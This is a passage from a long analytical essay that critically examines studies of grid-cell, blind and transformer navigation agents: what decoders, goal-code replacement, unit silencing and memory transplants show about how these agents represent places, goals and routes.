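The advantage over the place-cell agent was more than twice as large in the maze as in the open arena. All the intervals exclude zero.

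### What else the decoders could have read

These results show that the policy LSTM contained information about the goal's distance and direction. But a linear decoder can subtract one position from the other itself, so the LSTM may not have done the subtraction, let alone used modular arithmetic.

Suppose the agent and the goal are equally likely to be anywhere in a square arena. An agent near the west wall usually has the goal to its east, so its position alone partly predicts the goal's direction. A linear decoder given only the agent's coordinates would predict the cosine and sine of that direction with a correlation of about 0.64. Adding the goal's coordinates would raise the correlation to about 0.90. A decoder could therefore score well on direction even if the agent's LSTM only passed on the two positions.

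The place-cell agent is a useful control because its policy network received exact information about its own position and the goal's. If passing that information on were enough to explain the grid-cell agent's direction scores, the place-cell agent should have scored at least as well. It scored lower, which suggests that the grid-cell agent's LSTM held the direction, or the two positions, in a form that was easier to decode linearly. The plain agent is a weaker control because some of its deficit may reflect a poorer estimate of its own position.

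Distance is harder to explain this way, since a linear decoder cannot square coordinates or take a square root. But the decoder could be using the value estimate, which falls with distance from the goal and is a weighted sum of the LSTM's activities.

Banino and colleagues also tested whether the decoded quantities were related to behaviour by comparing the decoding error in each episode with how accurately the agent headed for the goal over the next several steps. In the supplement, they report a correlation of r = 0.22 for both distance and direction, but the confidence intervals are negative (−0.32 to −0.09 for distance and −0.38 to −0.15 for direction). The correlations are probably missing their minus signs, since −0.22 lies inside both intervals and would fit the researchers' conclusion that a more accurate goal vector goes with more accurate homing.

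At that size, decoding error accounts for only about 5% of the variation in homing accuracy. The link could also have a common cause. If the agent misjudges its position after being moved, its goal vector will be wrong and it will set off in the wrong direction, whichever internal signal steers it.

The neuroscientists Francesco Savelli and James Knierim raise a similar concern in a 2018 commentary, which Portside republished as *AI Mimics Brain Codes for Navigation*. They point out that the evidence for vector calculations is indirect and correlational, and that the researchers could not manipulate the calculations directly. Banino and colleagues did manipulate one input by replacing the goal code with the code for another place.

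### A value map that ignores walls

The agent's value estimate also contains spatial information. Banino and colleagues plotted it across the floor of a maze whose doors open and close at random each time the agent reaches the goal. The maze measured 11 by 17 squares, while those the agent had trained in measured 11 by 11. Value fell roughly with straight-line distance from the goal, including in the part of the maze that extended beyond the training size.

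An agent's reward depends on how long it takes to reach the goal. Two places on opposite sides of a wall can be equally far from the goal in a straight line even though one requires a long detour. In a maze with changing doors, the agent often cannot know how long its route will be, so straight-line distance is a reasonable basis for estimating value.

The map suggests that the network learned a relation between the two position codes that holds for new goals and in a larger space. Values memorised for particular places would not extend so smoothly. However, the researchers show the map for only one maze and report no measure of how closely value follows distance.

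In the larger mazes, the grid-cell agent averaged 366.5 points per episode, compared with 175.7 for the place-cell agent and 219.4 for the plain agent, which had no position code. Bush and colleagues describe a limitation of place cells that may be relevant to the place-cell agent's low score. An animal can navigate by moving so that its place-cell activity becomes more like the activity it remembers from the goal, but this works only within the width of the largest place field. Beyond that distance, the two patterns have nothing in common, so comparing them gives no direction.

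### Shortcuts as evidence

According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Grow Brainlike Navigation Cells*, Banino believes the agent's use of shortcuts demonstrates vector-based navigation. An agent that had only memorised a route would keep following it when a shorter one opened up.

The researchers tested this in two mazes. In the first, five parallel corridors separated the start from the goal, each with a door at the near end. Only the door at one side was open at first, and all five opened after the agent had reached the goal once. The grid-cell agent strongly preferred the doors that gave the most direct route. It averaged 124.1 points, compared with 60.9 for the place-cell agent and 59.7 for the plain agent.

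In the second maze, the shortest corridor to the goal stayed closed at both ends throughout training, so the agents could not enter it or see inside. The grid-cell and place-cell agents performed about equally well with the corridor closed. When it opened at test time, the grid-cell agent used it, while the other two agents mostly kept to the longer routes they had learned.

To choose an unfamiliar corridor, the agent needed some information about the goal's direction from its current position. The choice is therefore stronger evidence that this information affected its movements than decoding is. But the shortcuts do not reveal how the agent calculated the direction, because it would take the same corridor whether it used remainders or subtracted ordinary coordinates.

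### Which of the two codes makes the difference

The grid-cell agent differed from the place-cell agent in both its current position code and its goal code, so its better performance might come from either. Another control agent had the same position-tracking network as the grid-cell agent but gave its policy the predicted place-cell and head-direction activities instead of the linear layer's activities. It performed much worse. Since those predictions come directly from the linear layer, the form of the codes seems to matter as well as the information in them. But this control also changed both codes at once, so it can't separate their effects either.

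Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, varied the two separately. Their simulated robots learned to navigate mazes from a fixed set of recorded movements. The researchers described each goal g by its shortest-path distances from a set of landmarks, a₁ to a_K:

φ(g) = [d(a₁, g), …, d(a_K, g)]

They could then estimate the distance from any place s to the goal by finding the shortest trip that passes through a landmark:

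d̂(s, g) = minᵢ [d(aᵢ, s) + φᵢ(g)]

This shows, without training a decoder, how much distance information the goal code contains. Sakib and colleagues consider a trained decoder uninformative in this setting because it could learn the maze's layout itself and work out the distances from any code that identifies the goal.

Exact distances gave no consistent advantage over distances estimated by a trained network. Six of nine comparisons showed no clear difference, and the other three did not all favour exact distances. The researchers then corrupted the exact code until it ranked distant goals roughly in reverse order. In a large maze, the success rates of two learning methods fell by 6.4 and 5.1 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance variation.

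Changing how the robots represented their own position had a much larger effect. The researchers gave the policy 256 extra inputs, which were the sines and cosines of 128 waves across the floor, with random directions and wavelengths. These inputs rise and fall repeatedly with position, somewhat like the activities of grid-like units. In the same large maze, this raised one method's success rate from 32% to 84%.

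These robots received their coordinates directly and did not have to remember the goal, so the result may not carry over to the grid-cell agent. But it suggests that a repeating code may help that agent mainly by making nearby positions easier for the policy to tell apart, rather than by making a vector to the goal easier to compute. Banino and colleagues could test this by giving the agent a grid-like code for its current position and a place-like code for the goal, and then the reverse.

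## What happens when the remembered goal is changed or removed

Even if a decoder can read the goal's direction from the policy network, the agent may not steer by it. Banino and colleagues tested whether it does in three experiments. They replaced the goal code with the code for another place, trained an agent that never received the goal code, and silenced a quarter of the goal code's units.

### Replacing the goal code

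The researchers froze the weights of an agent trained in the open arena and ran it for one 90-second episode. After it had reached the goal six times, they picked a random point it had visited and replaced the goal code with the position code from that point. The agent went straight to the new place, where there was no goal, and circled it. Rats do much the same in a water maze after an experimenter removes the platform.

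The substitute was a genuine code from the same arena, so the policy network received the kind of input it had handled throughout training. Because the weights were frozen, the agent could not have learned the new destination by further training. The agent still followed the new code, even though it had just made several trips to the real goal and the policy LSTM's own memory might have retained that goal's location or a habit of heading there.

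The agent probably circled because it had hardly ever been in this situation. In training, reaching the goal always brought a reward and a jump to a random location. At the false goal it received neither, so it stayed where its position code roughly matched the goal code, and every step away would have produced a short vector pointing back.

Banino and colleagues' published evidence from swapping the agent's goal code is a picture of its path to one false goal. They do not report a success rate over repeated swaps or an average distance from the target. They also do not report swapping the place-cell agent's goal code. Without that comparison, the result shows that the agent follows its goal code, but not that a grid-like code makes any difference.

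An agent's destination can also depend on how it represents the places around it. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studies agents that receive a description of the goal as an input. When the researchers started an agent close to its goal, it headed for the nearest region whose representation resembled the goal's, even if a shorter path led directly to the goal. They then gave every location in one room a representation that was the exact negative of the goal's. The agent avoided that room and found other routes, although its goal had not changed.

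The equivalent for the grid-cell agent would be to alter its current position code, which Banino and colleagues left intact in all three experiments. If the agent steers by comparing its position code with its goal code, shifting the position code should send it to the wrong place even when the goal code is correct.

### Training without the goal code

In the second experiment, the researchers trained a grid-cell agent whose policy network never received the goal code. It averaged 123 points per episode in the arena, or about 12 visits to the goal. The full agent averaged 289, and the plain agent, which had neither code, averaged 112.

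The position code was therefore of little use to an agent with no record of where it had found the goal. The agent could in principle have kept that record in its policy LSTM, which received the position code when the reward arrived, but it apparently did not learn to do so reliably in a billion steps of training. Most of the full agent's success in the arena thus depends on its built-in slot for the goal code.

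This experiment compares two agents with different training, so it does not show what a trained agent would do if it lost its goal code. Setting the code to zero partway through an episode would test that, but Banino and colleagues do not report doing so. During training, zeros meant that the agent had not yet found the goal, so it would probably start searching again. If it went straight back to the goal instead, its LSTM must have kept its own record of the goal.

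### Silencing the grid-like units

The third experiment tested how much the grid-like units contribute to the goal code. The researchers set 64 of the goal code's 256 units to zero and left the current position code alone.

They expected an ordinary agent to fail completely under this treatment because its goal vector could end up pointing almost anywhere. If the agent uses the simple method of subtracting coordinates, it computes its displacement from the goal as A(g* − g), where g* is the goal code and g is the position code. Zeroing unit i of the goal code then changes the result by −Aᵢg*ᵢ, where Aᵢ is that unit's weights and g*ᵢ is its activity at the goal, and there would be 64 such errors.

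The researchers therefore trained a new agent with gaps in its goal code. Every 100 training steps, they chose a new random 20% of the units to silence. They took the best-performing agent from this training and tested it for 100 episodes in each of three conditions:

| Units silenced in the goal code | Average score | Correlation of decoded with true distance |
|---|---|---|
| The 64 most grid-like | 126.1 | 0.38 |
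| 64 at random, sparing strong heading units | 152.5 | 0.45 |
| 64 with several active patches but no lattice | 151.7 | not reported |

The last group came from 174 units that were active in 3 to 13 separate patches, failed the gridness test and had no strong heading preference. Silencing the most grid-like units did more harm than either alternative and left less information about the goal's distance in the policy LSTM. The paper says that information about the whole goal vector fell, but it gives figures only for distance, although direction matters more for deciding which way to turn.

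The grid-like and random conditions differ by 26.4 points, or fewer than three visits per episode. The standard deviation across episodes was about 70 points, so the difference is 0.38 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen episode from the random condition would score higher than one from the grid-like condition about 61% of the time.

Banino and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.42 for this effect, which is too narrow. The standard error they cite for an effect size d, with n₁ and n₂ episodes in the two conditions, is

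SE = √[(n₁ + n₂) / (n₁n₂) + d² / (2(n₁ + n₂))]

With 100 episodes in each condition, the standard error is about 0.14 and the interval runs from roughly 0.10 to 0.66. Leaving out the first term, which contributes nearly all the uncertainty when an effect is small, gives the printed interval. The corrected interval still excludes zero, but it includes effects from very slight to fairly large. It also covers only variation between episodes from a single trained agent, so another training run might give a different result.

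### Why the difference is hard to interpret

In the supplement, Banino and colleagues call the impact "relatively mild" and attribute this to the agent's training. An agent that has always worked with an incomplete goal code can learn to manage without any particular part of it. A laboratory animal usually learns with an intact brain, so it has no such preparation before surgery.

Research on image-recognition networks supports this explanation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits while silencing 10, 20 or 30% of their units. Removing up to that fraction of units after training reduced accuracy very little. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that dropout spreads information about each image category across all the units in a layer,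 which greatly reduces the harm from removing any one of them. The small effect in the navigation agent may therefore understate how much an ordinary agent relies on its grid-like units.

The same training could also exaggerate the difference between the conditions. The agent had trained with random units silenced, so the random condition added only slightly to a familiar kind of damage, while silencing the most grid-like units was less familiar. In the standard agent, about 55 units passed the gridness test. If the new agent had a similar number, silencing the top 64 would have removed all of them, while silencing a random 64 would have removed only about 14.

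If similar units can stand in for one another, silencing any whole group of them could do more harm than silencing the same number of units scattered across the layer. The comparison with patchy units doesn't rule this out, because that condition silenced only 64 of the 174 patchy units and left 110 similar ones in place. A fairer control would silence an entire group of 64 similar units without lattices.

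The researchers also do not report how well this agent scored with its goal code intact, so the total harm from silencing is unknown. All three scores are far below the standard agent's 289, and the lowest is close to the 123 points of the agent that never had a goal code. Silencing any quarter of the code may be very damaging, or training with gaps may have produced an agent that never learned to use the code well, in which case silencing would have done less harm.

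A difference specific to grid-like units is still informative, because distinctive activity is a poor guide to importance. Morcos and colleagues measured how selectively each unit in their digit-recognition networks responded to one digit, and found almost no correlation (0.095) between that selectivity and the harm caused by removing the unit. The navigation result at least shows that gridness, or something that goes with it, predicted which units this agent needed more. Units with high gridness might also have larger activities or distinguish positions more finely, and the navigation researchers did not match the groups for either.

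In DeepMind's announcement, Banino and colleagues wrote that grid-like representations were "critical for vector-based navigation" and gave the silencing experiment as an example. The goal code as a whole seems critical, since the agent trained without it did little better than the plain agent. The evidence for the grid-like units within it is much weaker.

### How well the agent navigates

The researchers also compared complete agents in the open arena and in two kinds of multi-room maze. Both kinds of maze had a new layout and goal location every episode. The routes stayed the same throughout an episode in one kind, while in the other, doors opened or closed at random each time the agent reached the goal. A professional game player who co-wrote the paper provided human scores.

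| Environment | Episode length | Grid-cell agent | Place-cell agent | Plain agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open arena | 90 s | 289 | 238 | 112 | – |
| Maze with fixed routes | 90 s | 346.5 | 258.8 | 137.0 | 261 |
| Maze with changing doors | 90 s | 284.3 | 90.5 | 48.7 | 240.5 |
| Larger maze with changing doors | 210 s | 366.5 | 175.7 | 219.4 | – |

The human had 10 practice episodes, or 15 minutes, in each kind of maze before 20 test episodes. The agent trained for a billion steps, about 193 days of simulated time. Banino and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is hard to interpret and note that the human also had a lifetime of experience navigating.

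The place-cell agent is a more informative comparison because it also had a stored goal code. In the arena, the researchers tested versions whose place cells all had the same width, trying three widths, and the table shows the best one. Two other versions had place cells of varied sizes, modelled on the active patches of the grid-like units. The one with 660 place cells scored 212, and the one with 256, the same number as the units in the grid-cell agent's position code, scored 225. The number of inputs alone therefore can't explain the grid-cell agent's advantage. Walczak and colleagues left that explanation open in their comparison of position codes for simulated robots.

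The agents differed most when the doors changed. The grid-cell agent scored 18% lower than it did in the maze with fixed routes, while the place-cell and plain agents each scored about 65% lower. A remembered route stops working when a door on it closes, but the direction to the goal is still useful. Two other agents with large external memories, trained by reward alone, also did poorly in both kinds of maze, so more memory alone did not solve the problem.

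Episodes in the larger maze were longer, so its scores need to be compared per minute. The grid-cell agent earned about 105 points per minute there, compared with 190 in the normal-sized maze. The place-cell agent's rate fell from 60 to 50, while the plain agent's rose from 32 to 63. One possible reason for the plain agent's surprising improvement is that the researchers used only the best-performing copy of each agent for this test. The grid-cell agent was still the best of the three, but its rate dropped sharply despite its higher total, and its lead over the plain agent shrank from nearly six times to 1.7 times.

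### What the shortcuts add

The replacement experiment took place in an open arena, where the agent could travel in any direction and had no fixed route to repeat. In the shortcut mazes, a familiar route competed with the goal's direction. In the maze with the newly opened corridor, the place-cell agent mostly kept to its old routes even though it encoded the goal's location accurately. Evidently, the agent needed both a stored goal location and a policy that could get a useful direction from it.

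The other shortcut test, with five parallel corridors, is a straightened version of the sunburst maze that Tolman and his colleagues used in 1946. They trained rats on a roundabout path to food, then blocked it and opened a set of new paths fanning out in different directions. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 took the path leading towards the food. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed 47 such experiments, including the original, and found that animals or people took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of them. Choosing a path next to the blocked one was more common, at 32%. Banino and colleagues liken their agent's shortcuts to those of mammals, but mammals seldom favour the shortcut in this maze.

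Duvelle and Grieves also discuss simpler ways to find a shortcut. An animal can approach a visible cue near the goal, or add up its movements on the way there and remember the total as a single displacement. The second method could also work for the agent, because in both shortcut tests the simulator returned it to the same starting point, facing the same way, after each visit to the goal. One remembered displacement would have been enough, without comparing the current position code with the goal code. This would not work in the arena, where each trip began somewhere new. The arena therefore provides better evidence that the agent relates two locations to each other, while the shortcut mazes provide better evidence that the goal's direction can override a learned route.

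An agent can also succeed in the sunburst maze without a map of the routes. The hand-built model in *Navigating with grid and place cells in cluttered environments* usually found the right path by following its goal vector, avoiding walls, and exploring at random when it got stuck. The model had a map of connections between places but did not use it here.

Banino told Quanta Magazine that the work gave "a proof of principle that grid cells are used for taking shortcuts". However, the shortcut tests compared whole agents, and the researchers did not silence the grid-like units or replace the goal code in either maze. If replacing the goal code made the agent choose a different one of the five doors, that would show the code guides its choice of shortcut.

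### One slot for one goal

The replacement experiment shows that the stored code is enough to set the agent's destination when the rest of the network is unchanged. If choosing a goal means only that the stored location determines where the agent goes, then this agent chooses its goal. But its design and training made this result very likely.

The agent has one slot for a goal code, which the program fills only when the agent reaches the reward. The goal stays in the same place for the whole episode, so throughout a billion steps of training, a filled slot always held the location where the agent could earn its next 10 points. Reward therefore trained the agent to head for whatever location the slot contained.

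Replacing the code separated the stored location from the location of the reward, but not knowledge of a goal from pursuit of it. The agent has no second place to store a goal that it knows about but is not currently pursuing. One could describe the agent as misinformed about where its goal was, or as having acquired a new goal. Both descriptions predict the same path, so this design cannot distinguish them.

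This limitation comes from the training as much as from the architecture. The goal code is one of several inputs to the policy network, which could learn to ignore it under some conditions. If the agent had two memory slots for goals with different rewards, or a signal that a stored goal no longer gave a reward, it might learn to remember a goal's location while heading elsewhere. The existing agent's training did not reward this, so when the agent misses its goal, the likely causes are a wrong position estimate, a badly computed direction or the randomness in its choice of actions.

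The hand-built model in *Navigating with grid and place cells in cluttered environments* distinguishes remembered places from the current destination. It saves a grid code for every place it adds to its map, and a separate procedure selects one as the current destination. When an obstacle blocks the way to the final goal, the procedure works back along a remembered path until it finds a place that the agent can head for directly. The final goal's code remains in memory during the detour. However, the selection procedure is also hand-built, so the model does not show that a network would learn one through training.

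Researchers can also intervene on representations that a network has learned to keep in its memory. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this with a recurrent agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. It used decoders to find the patterns in the agent's cell state that represented its plans, then added those patterns to make the agent form and carry out a worse plan in puzzles that offered a shortcut. The agent's designers had not given it an input for a plan, so the experiment revealed a dependence that the agent had learned.

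A similar study of the grid-cell agent could begin with the policy LSTM's memory. Researchers could replace the goal code, then try to decode the real goal's location from that memory while the agent circled the false one. They would need to test the decoder on episodes with new goals, and at moments when the real goal's location could not be inferred from the agent's position and movements. If the decoder succeeded, the agent would be retaining information about the real goal while pursuing the false one, which would make this a conflict trial in which the experimenters had supplied the competing goal.

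## What an agent's memory keeps about places and routes

The grid-cell agent had a slot reserved for the location of its goal, but most recurrent agents keep everything they remember about their surroundings in a single hidden state. To find out what that state contains, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to cross unfamiliar houses without vision (*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*).

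These "blind" agents have no camera or sense of touch, but at every step they receive their exact position and heading relative to their starting point, along with the goal's coordinates in the same frame. Unlike some of the reward-trained agents described earlier, they do not have to work out their own position or remember the goal. Decoding either location from the hidden state would therefore prove little, because the hidden state might only contain a copy of the input. But no input describes the walls, so if the memory contains information about the layout of a new house, the agent must have gathered it while moving through it.

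### Crossing an unseen house

An agent can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. Its network is an LSTM with three layers of 512 units, so its memory consists of 3,072 numbers, counting both hidden and cell states. The network also receives its previous action and a signal that changes only within half a metre of the goal. Wijmans and colleagues added this signal because the agents did not learn to stop reliably without it.

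Training took about 2 billion steps in 483 digitised buildings. An agent earned 2.5 points for stopping within 20 centimetres of the goal. On every other step, its reward was

r = d − d′ − 0.001

where d and d′ are the lengths of the shortest walkable route to the goal before and after the step. Wijmans and colleagues stress that nothing in the network's design favours mapping. The reward does depend on the walls, though. If the goal is just behind a wall and the only door is some way back, walking up to the wall lengthens the route and costs points. Over billions of steps, such penalties could teach an agent a good deal about how houses tend to be laid out. The agents received no rewards during testing.

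In 1,008 test trips through 18 new buildings, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time. The researchers also scored how direct each path was. A failed trip scores zero, and a successful one scores

d / max(d, l)

where d is now the length of the shortest route from start to goal and l is the length of the agent's path. Walking 16 metres where 10 would do scores 62.5%, and the blind agents averaged 62.9%. A hand-written wall-following rule scored 46%, even though it had an oracle to help it. Agents without memory failed entirely, according to Georgia Tech's *Like Humans and Animals, AI Agents Find Their Way Through Memory*.

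The trained agents also followed walls, but only because the house was new to them. When the researchers trained an agent in a single building with a fixed coordinate system, it took the shortest routes and scored 99%. Training had stored that building's layout in the agent's weights, which it cannot do for a new house.

### Bumping into things

The agents have no collision sensor, but they can detect a collision when a forward step moves them less than it should, which requires comparing their new position with a remembered one. Using the agents' memory, a linear decoder classified with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. Its accuracy was 96% when it used only 10 of the memory's 3,072 numbers.

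Wijmans and colleagues also measured how far back an agent's useful memory reaches. They rebuilt the memory from only the most recent steps and checked how well the agent navigated. Performance improved as they included more steps, up to about 1,000, over which an agent travels 89 metres on average.

Cutting off a trained agent's memory leaves it with a record of recent steps that it might never have taken if it had really started where the shortened memory begins. The researchers therefore trained other agents with limited memory from the outset. These agents did better than agents whose memory was cut off after training, but even with a limit of 256 steps, the longest the researchers could feasibly train, they did not match an agent with unlimited memory.

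An agent can remember something for a long time without storing a map. An agent following a wall, for example, might only need to remember where it first hit the wall, so that it can tell when it has gone all the way round. To show that the memory holds more than this, researchers need a task in which knowledge of the house would help.

### Transplanting a memory

Wijmans and colleagues let an agent travel from a start to a goal, then copied its final memory into a second agent with the same design and sensors. They put the second agent at the original start and had it make the same trip. They had trained it to navigate with memories copied this way, without changing the first agent. The test houses were new to both agents.

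Successors that started with a trained agent's memory scored 85.0% for path efficiency, about 13 points higher than the control successors, which scored roughly 72%. Some controls started with an empty memory, and others with the memory of an untrained LSTM that the researchers had moved along the first agent's path. The controls are a fairer baseline than the first agents, whose score of 62.9% makes the memory's contribution look larger than it was. The successors' score leaves out the 5% of trips on which the first agent never reached the goal, and without those trips the first agents would have scored about 66%.

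Thirteen points is still a large gain. The result for the untrained memories also shows that an LSTM has to learn what to keep from a journey to produce a useful record of it.

The researchers compare the 85.0% with the 84% scored by the best agents with cameras, and conclude that a blind agent's memories are as valuable as vision. But the successor had the memory of a complete earlier trip through the house, whereas the agents with cameras were seeing it for the first time.

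The transplanted memory helped just as much when the successor had to travel from the goal back to the start. The memory might hold a list of positions, because the successor receives its own coordinates and could head for the remembered positions in either order. A list of moves to replay would not help equally in both directions.

Such a list would also let the successor skip detours. Wijmans and colleagues labelled 216 of the first agents' trips by hand and found that 62% contained at least one excursion, a stretch of path that roughly forms a loop. The average excursion took 101 steps and covered about 8 metres. To check whether successors skipped these, the researchers measured the average distance from points on the first agent's path to the successor's path, then subtracted the average distance from points on the successor's path to the first agent's. If the first agent went into a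 side room and the successor walked past it, the first distance is large and the second is small. The difference was 0.52 with a trained agent's memory, compared with 0.21 with an empty memory and 0.23 with an untrained agent's memory.

A successor would need more than a list of positions in memory to cross floor that the first agent never touched. On trips where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the successor's path averaged 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path, or 0.55 metres on return trips. The researchers take this as evidence that the memory includes inferences about unvisited space, for example that an agent that has walked along two sides of a room can also cross it diagonally. However, 0.32 metres is little more than one step forward. A successor with an empty memory would also stray from the old path, so the distance is evidence only when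 combined with the successor's higher efficiency.

In another experiment, the researchers trained successors that received no position or heading and relied only on the transplanted memory and their own previous actions. These successors often completed trips of up to 5 metres. They did better on return trips, where they could make progress just by turning round and walking forward.

### Decoding a floor plan

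The transplant shows that the memory is useful to another agent, but not what information it holds about any particular wall. Wijmans and colleagues therefore trained a decoder, a neural network with several layers, to draw a floor plan from an agent's final memory, marking each spot as free or blocked. They limited its predictions to places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path.

They scored each plan by its overlap with the true one, dividing the area the two share by the area that either covers. If two plans each mark 60 squares as free and agree on 30 of them, together they cover 90 squares and the overlap is 33%. Plans decoded from trained agents had an average overlap of 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for untrained networks moved along the same paths.

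The decoded floor plans were rough, with an overlap of 32.5%, but some details were right even where the agent had not been. For example, after an agent had walked close to one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The decoder may have learned this pattern from the many houses in its own training data. The researchers acknowledge that the decoder needs such general knowledge as well as the agent's memory.

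A remembered path also reveals much of a floor plan, since the agent can only have walked where the floor was free. Another decoder could draw plans from the path itself, with collisions marked, instead of from the agent's memory. If those plans were equally good, the memory would not need to contain anything more map-like than a record of the agent's journey.

Wijmans and colleagues use the word "map" for any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts. They note that their agents do not meet the stricter definition of a cognitive map that O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel published in 1978. That definition requires an agent to reach its goal from anywhere without being told where it starts, and ties the map to place and grid cells.

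### Agents that can see

One might expect an agent with better senses to have a better map. The researchers repeated the floor-plan test on an agent with a depth camera, which measures the distance to surrounding surfaces, and obtained mixed results:

| Agent | Measure | Trained memory | Untrained memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Overlap | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| Depth camera | Overlap | 40.1% | 42.9% |
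| Depth camera | Balanced accuracy | 61.8% | 53.1% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the decoder's accuracy on free spots and its accuracy on blocked ones. Overlap and balanced accuracy can disagree because ignoring the memory sometimes raises a decoder's overlap. If 43% of the area is free, a decoder that marks everything as free gets an overlap of 43% and a balanced accuracy of 50%, which is chance level. The untrained memory's scores are close to these, so its decoder may have been doing something similar. If so, balanced accuracy is the better guide, and it is modestly higher for the trained memory.

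Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the evidence is not convincing either way. They could not repeat the transplant because agents with cameras already take nearly the shortest route, which leaves a successor almost no room to improve. They conjecture that agents learn to build maps only when a task has no easier solution. An agent that can see a doorway can walk through it without remembering the room behind. They add that such an agent might still keep a sparser record, such as which rooms connect, and rely on its camera for the details.

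Later work with a real robot partly supports these findings. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) decoded a map of the surrounding 3 by 3 metres from the recurrent memory of an agent that could see. The map was centred on the robot, so some of it may have come from current sensor readings. When the researchers erased the memory every three seconds, the success rate fell from 100% to 75%. The agent therefore used its memory, but a few seconds of it was enough for most trips, whereas the blind agents needed hundreds of steps.

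Wijmans suggested to Georgia Tech that, since mammals, insects and now AI agents build maps, "perhaps mapping is the natural solution to navigation". The results for agents with cameras suggest, more narrowly, that mapping is a natural solution when an agent cannot navigate by its current sensory input alone.

### The missing detours

The blind agents' memory kept some parts of a journey more accurately than others. Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders to recover an agent's positions up to 256 steps earlier from its memory at one moment. For positions 100 steps back, the decoders were off by 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for decoders given the memory from an unrelated trip.

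The errors were larger for positions on a detour. Another decoder, which marked everywhere the agent had been, made less confident predictions for detours than for the rest of the path. The researchers concluded that the agent "forgets" its detours and that its map is "selective and task dependent".

The way they measured error may exaggerate the effect. They divided each error by the distance between the past position and the agent's current one:

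relative error = ‖ŝ − s‖ / ‖s − s₀‖

where s is the true past position, ŝ the decoded one and s₀ the agent's current position. An error of 1 metre counts as 0.25 if the past position is 4 metres away, but as 1 if it is 1 metre away. An agent that has just come back from a loop is often close to places it visited on the loop, so errors there may count for more.

An agent's past position is also harder to guess on a detour. A decoder given only the agent's starting point and current position can guess that, 50 steps ago, the agent was somewhere between the two. This works for a direct route but fails for a detour, so decoding errors would be larger for detours even if the memory kept both kinds of path equally poorly. To test for forgetting, the researchers could measure how much the memory improves on this guess for each kind of path.

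If the agents do discard detours, their memories mix information about the house with information about what they are trying to do. Suppose an agent on its way to a kitchen enters a study, finds no way through and returns to the hall. Both rooms are part of the house, but only the hall is on the way to the kitchen. If a decoder could recover the hall but not the study, the difference would reflect the agent's task as well as its surroundings. The agent may still have registered the study, used that information to turn back, and then lost it.

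The evidence for task dependence is indirect, because every agent had the same kind of task. A more direct test would move a trained agent along the same path twice with different goal coordinates, much as the researchers moved untrained networks along recorded paths. The path and the house would be the same both times, so if a room such as the study were easier to decode from the agent's memory when the goal lay in its direction, the goal must have affected what the memory kept.

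Decoders for future positions beat chance 10 steps ahead, but further ahead they made large errors when the agent was going to turn back. Wijmans and colleagues reason that an agent trained to reach its goal quickly would not enter a dead end if it had predicted that it would have to come out again. On this reading, the decoded position is closer to where the agent would end up if its present course worked out. Janny and colleagues also decoded future positions from their robot's memory but found no evidence of correct long-term plans.

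### A memory that keeps every step

The transformer in *From Memories to Maps* keeps a separate entry, or token, for each step of its experience, so unlike an LSTM, it does not have to discard its record of a detour to store something else. Each token records where the agent was, what it did, where it ended up and whether it found a reward. Given these tokens and a current location, the transformer has to choose a move. In each of its three layers, an attention mechanism determines how much each token contributes to the processing of the other tokens and the current location.

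The researchers trained this network by supervision, showing it the best move for each situation, rather than by reward. One task used a grid of 5 by 5 squares. In place of a view, each square had a random list of ten numbers, and neighbouring squares had somewhat similar lists. The lists and the reward's location were new in every test. After coming across the reward once, the network usually chose near-optimal moves. When its recorded experience contained only a roundabout path to the reward, it found a shorter one in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random moves.

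By the second layer, a linear decoder could recover the current location to within about one square, along with the angle from there to the goal. Both could also be decoded from individual memory entries, so the network had added the step's location and the direction from there to the goal to the original experience.

On an open grid, the best move follows almost directly from the direction of the goal, so it is not surprising that a network trained to produce that move computes the angle. To find out which memories the computation depends on, the researchers blocked the current location's access to selected entries, one layer at a time. Blocking made decisions worse only in the second layer, and only for entries about places near the current location or the goal, not the squares in between.

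A planner that traced a path from square to square would need those squares. This network appears to compare two locations and move in the direction of the difference, much as Banino and colleagues hoped their grid-cell agent would do with its position and goal codes. But blocking an entry removes everything in it, so the experiment shows that the network needs these memories but doesn't show that it acts on the decoded angle specifically.

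The network's second task was a maze of 127 locations in which each passage splits in two. From most places, the best move is back towards the entrance. The network has to choose between left and right at only six locations, which lie on the path from the entrance to the reward. In this maze, the researchers found little sign of a direction to the goal, but they could decode whether a memory entry was on that path. This information appeared in earlier layers for the entries closest to the reward and furthest from it, and in later layers for those between.

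The network relied on these tagged entries. Its choices were as good as before when the researchers let the last layer use only entries about the current location that were on the critical path, but they got worse when the layer could use only entries off that path.

The network's knowledge of the place was easier to separate from the goal on the grid than in the branching maze. Removing the reward barely changed how the network represented the grid's squares, but the reward had a stronger influence on how it represented the maze. A tag that marks a passage as part of the route to the reward is accurate information about the maze, but it would have to change if the reward moved, even if the passages did not.

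## What a decoder can show about knowing and choosing

When an agent heads straight for its goal, the goal's direction is also the direction it has chosen. Its next action follows from that direction, and its expected reward rises as it gets closer. A decoder trained on one of these quantities can therefore score well by detecting another. For example, the decoders that Banino and colleagues fitted to the grid-cell agent might have detected the direction the agent was about to move.

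### Nine hundred successes and a hundred conflicts

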